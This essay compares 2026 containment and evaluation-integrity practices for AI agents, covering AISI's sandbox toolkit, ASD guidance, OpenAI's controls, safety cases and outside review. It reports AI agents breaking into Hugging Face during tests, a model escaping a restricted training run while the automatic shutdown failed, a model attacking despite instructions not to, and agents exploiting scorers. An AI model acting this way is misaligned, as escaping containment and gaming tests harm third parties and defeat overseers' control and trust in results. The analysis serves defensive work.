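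A laboratory can look for shared causes without estimating any probabilities. It lists each layer's administrator, access credentials, supplier and underlying software. Any entry that appears under two layers is a shared cause.

A monitor contains the agent only if the alarm sounds and the run then stops. If each step works 95% of the time, both work only about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so this layer fails nearly 10% of the time instead of 5%.

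### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI built its sandboxing toolkit because existing sandboxes were too limited for tests of agents. Some could run Python code securely, for example, but kept the agent away from files or the internet even when a task required them. The toolkit has three plugins for Inspect, the institute's testing framework:

- Docker Compose runs one or more containers on a single machine and is the easiest to set up.
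- Kubernetes manages larger groups of containers, and starts and stops them as the test requires.
- Proxmox gives each test its own virtual machines, for evaluations that carry a high risk.

The toolkit includes a protocol that helps testers choose between them. UK AISI intended technical staff and the senior person responsible for the risk to make this decision together, case by case. It has also helped METR, Apollo Research and its American counterpart, CAISI, adopt the plugins, so none of them has to build a sandbox from scratch.

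When the institute released the toolkit, it was mainly concerned that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure. In the July 2026 incident, the testers had deliberately left the internet connection open, and a good sandbox could not make up for that bad decision.

The tighter internet controls and live monitoring that AISI announced on 1 October would probably have stopped or shortened that incident. Its changes to evaluation design could also improve the scores, since agents are less likely to look for a workaround when a task has a proper solution. AISI called these measures the first phase of the work.

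None of these changes addresses the state of the hardware. Running Inspect outside the sandbox gives the test records some protection from the agent, but users still have to check the answer keys and reset the physical machines.

### The Australian Signals Directorate

ASD wrote its November 2026 guidance mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests of models' hacking ability. The guidance covers higher-risk tests, where an agent can run code or use credentials and networks, or where the testers have switched off some of the model's safeguards. It does not cover agents in everyday use.

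The guidance lists four key actions. Organisations should work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. They should limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. They should test their emergency shutdown. Finally, they should fix weaknesses and apply what they learn from incidents to later tests.

ASD also cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI's replay study supports this advice, since explicitly telling Mythos 5 not to attack didn't always stop it.

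This is sound advice on containment, and an organisation could follow much of it without AI specialists. But none of the four key actions addresses whether the answer key is right, the log is complete or the firmware is unchanged, so an organisation could carry out all four and still get a misleading score.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has the most elaborate design of the three, and it assumes that individual parts will fail. It requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. One set of network controls works at the sandbox and a second, independent set protects the surrounding cluster, so a mistake in one should not open a route to the internet. OpenAI also isolates, restricts or replaces the services that sandboxes can still reach, and has added controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

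In August, OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have a critical level of hacking ability. It therefore put Astra and all other cybersecurity work under its tightest security rules, and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including outside training and tests.

OpenAI tests these barriers with its own models, automating a 2016 proposal by Babcock and colleagues to put a human security researcher in the AI system's position and see what they could do. Repeated testing suits a system that changes every week, because any change may open a gap in a boundary that was previously sound. OpenAI found three kinds of weakness and strengthened its defences before resuming its most advanced training in October.

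The shutdown arrangements have a weaker record. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September a model in a restricted training run contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

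OpenAI described a faster arrangement in November. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, training work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a separate mechanism can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the person who acknowledged the September alert had given such an order immediately, the run would have ended in under 19 minutes. But OpenAI's monitoring rules allow about an hour for raising and checking an alert, so most of any delay will come before the order.

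OpenAI was also working on a system to end evaluations automatically if the staff it pages don't respond. This would help overnight, but September's failure is a reason to test it on real runs.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, about a system it expanded in response to the incident. The September alert is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the model would do.

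OpenAI's published plan offers much less protection for the integrity of test results. It includes training models not to exploit weaknesses in scorers. This may reduce cheating, but it doesn't protect a scorer from a model that still tries to exploit it. The plan assumes any machine, or even a whole cluster, may be compromised, and it limits how far the damage can spread. It doesn't describe how staff would confirm that a machine's firmware is clean before reusing the machine.

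| Practice | Isolation | Test data and scores | Logs and monitoring | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's toolkit | Three strengths of sandbox, with limits on tools, host and network | Harness outside the sandbox; answer keys left to the user | Harness controls each command from outside | Virtual machines protect the host; reset left to the user |
| AISI's October changes | Tighter control of internet access | Better design of tasks and environments | Monitoring during the test | No change announced |
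| ASD's key actions | Limited permissions and short-lived credentials | Not covered | Shutdown drills, and lessons from incidents | Not covered |
| OpenAI's plan | Virtual machines and two separate network layers | Training against exploiting scorers | Several layers of monitoring and a fast stop | Assumes machines may be compromised; no firmware check described |

All three organisations concentrate on isolation and monitoring, which is understandable after a summer of break-ins. Those incidents harmed other people and made headlines, while a wrong score may never be noticed. Hardware gets the least attention, perhaps because nobody has publicly reported an AI system altering firmware, and perhaps because many laboratories rent their machines and rely on the owner to look after them.

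### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures by the burden they place on developers. A light measure, such as an off-button within easy reach, is about as burdensome as adopting a software library. A medium one noticeably reduces performance or makes development harder. A heavy one, such as letting the system answer only a few multiple-choice questions, severely limits how well the system works, how easily people can develop it or how useful it is.

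Babcock and colleagues thought that light containment was enough for the research of 2016, but probably not for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. Most earlier proposals called for heavier containment, which they doubted competing laboratories would adopt.

Many of the measures that protect a score are light by this definition. Computing a hash takes seconds, and restoring the original test files before marking takes little more. Monitoring that needs a fifth more computing power is medium. An air gap is heavy for a company whose models run in a distant data centre, but it may be only medium for one that already has its own servers and a locked room. A laboratory worried mainly about wrong scores can therefore do a great deal with light measures, and the serious argument about burden is over containment.

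Strengthening containment in 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, caused OpenAI what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research." It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Many other jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. The delays held up safety and alignment work too, although OpenAI moved that work first.

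In September, OpenAI paused training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools for a second time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the earlier security upgrades had proved insufficient. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead. AISI also had to suspend its riskiest tests, and WDEZ, a US radio station, reported that Anthropic had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks.

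Much of this expense came from rebuilding systems in a hurry after something had gone wrong, which weakens it as evidence that containment is too burdensome. Babcock and colleagues wanted researchers to develop containment early, so that they could build it into their work and check it without needing it to be perfect the first time. A laboratory that starts with strong isolation may spend considerably less than OpenAI did, though it may also spend money on protection it turns out not to need.

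A false pass, when a dangerous model gets a good result, also has a cost. In the earlier example, 20% of models were dangerous and something turned half of the true warnings into passes. That let through 90 extra dangerous models per 1,000 tests, or about one in every 11 tests. Measures that prevented all of those alterations for $5,000 per test would pay for themselves if a false pass did more than about $56,000 of damage ($5,000 ÷ 0.09).

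That makes the measures a close call for a payroll system, but clearly worthwhile for a model that might help someone attack a hospital. If only 2% of models were dangerous, the break-even figure would rise to about $556,000. Much of the disagreement over burden is therefore about how common dangerous models are and how often results go wrong, and nobody has good figures for either.

The comparison also depends on who bears the losses. A two-week pause delays the developer's own work, while Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion that came out of OpenAI's tests. A company that counts only its own losses will tend to choose lighter containment than the public would want.

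Heavier isolation can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that fails a hacking test offline may succeed with tools from the internet. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful test result as a lower bound on ability, but a failed attempt does not set an upper limit. A developer that uses heavy isolation therefore has to spend money on good offline tools and on serious attempts to draw out what the model can do.

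The burden of a measure can also fall over time. Running a test inside an encrypted enclave was dozens of times slower than ordinary processing in an early prototype, but later hardware reduced the slowdown to a few per cent in well-configured systems. AISI's free toolkit similarly reduces the burden of using sandboxes. These reductions are the best argument for continuing to develop measures that look too burdensome today.

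### Using a safety case to make the decision

The evidence from all these measures is useful only if it affects a decision. A safety case can connect the evidence to a decision by breaking the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to meet a basic responsibility to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

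Suppose the payroll company wants to let its model install repairs for one small office while an engineer watches. Its safety case could rest on four claims:

1. The company tested the same model that it is about to use. The evidence is the hash of the weights.
2. The model properly repaired at least 90 of the 100 programs. The evidence is the scores, the two logs and a second marking on another machine.
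3. Those programs resemble the faults that occur in the payroll system. The evidence is a comparison with the past year's repairs.
4. The engineer will notice and reverse the mistakes that remain. The evidence is a trial in which a colleague plants some bad repairs for the engineer to find.

The air gap adds very little to this case. It supports part of the second claim, because it kept remote intruders out and stopped the model from looking up answers. It would matter far more in a safety case for running a dangerous test. A test can be safe to run without producing evidence that the model is safe to use. Babcock and colleagues noted that the tests needed to find out whether a system is safe to test may not be safe themselves.

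The company should also write down in advance what would defeat each claim and how it would respond. For instance, if an hour of the log is missing, the log can't support the second claim, and the model stays in the isolated copy of the payroll system until the engineers have repeated the test. Agreeing on this beforehand makes it harder for a manager with a deadline to explain away missing evidence. The case should also lapse when the model changes, since its evidence is about the old one.

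OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to training, where the risk now starts. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and investigations of misalignment incidents. It is sensible to include the investigations because a real incident can show that a claim in the safety case was false.

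OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. An aircraft engineer can draw on decades of experience with similar wings, but an AI developer may have only a few months' experience with a model, and its successor may behave differently.

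### Who could check the evidence

A company that writes its own safety case usually wants to conclude that its system is safe, so someone with less at stake should look for flaws in the case. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders assesses whether safeguards are adequate, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Both groups can see confidential evidence, but they are less independent than a reviewer from another organisation.

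OpenAI brought in outsiders after the Hugging Face incident. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed how the agents had behaved. Reviews like these can correct a company's account of what happened, but they come too late to stop a bad decision unless the company also invites reviewers in before it trains or releases the next model.

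Government institutes can do some of that earlier checking. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens of weaknesses by testing models before release, but that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on developers' goodwill. American plans for cybersecurity tests are also voluntary, so in either country a developer that expects an unwelcome result can decline.

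Britain is moving slowly towards common standards. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out practices that could later inform formal standards, and states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Agreed standards would give outside reviewers definite criteria to check against. Until then, each reviewer has to decide what counts as a good log or a proper reset, and the company under review may disagree.

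Outside checking adds risk, because every reviewer with access is another possible route for a leak or an intrusion. To address this, Hurel and colleagues' paper for RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, uses a matrix that sets types of access against types of risk. Reviewers rarely need every kind of access. Someone checking whether a log is complete needs the two records and the hashes held elsewhere, but not the model's weights.

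If the payroll company publishes a hash of its secret test set, a signed hardware report and a sample of transcripts, anyone can check them without special access. Outsiders still could not tell from these whether the tasks were good or whether the company had run other tests that it chose not to mention. For them to find out, a reviewer has to see the tasks and the full list of runs, and be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion.
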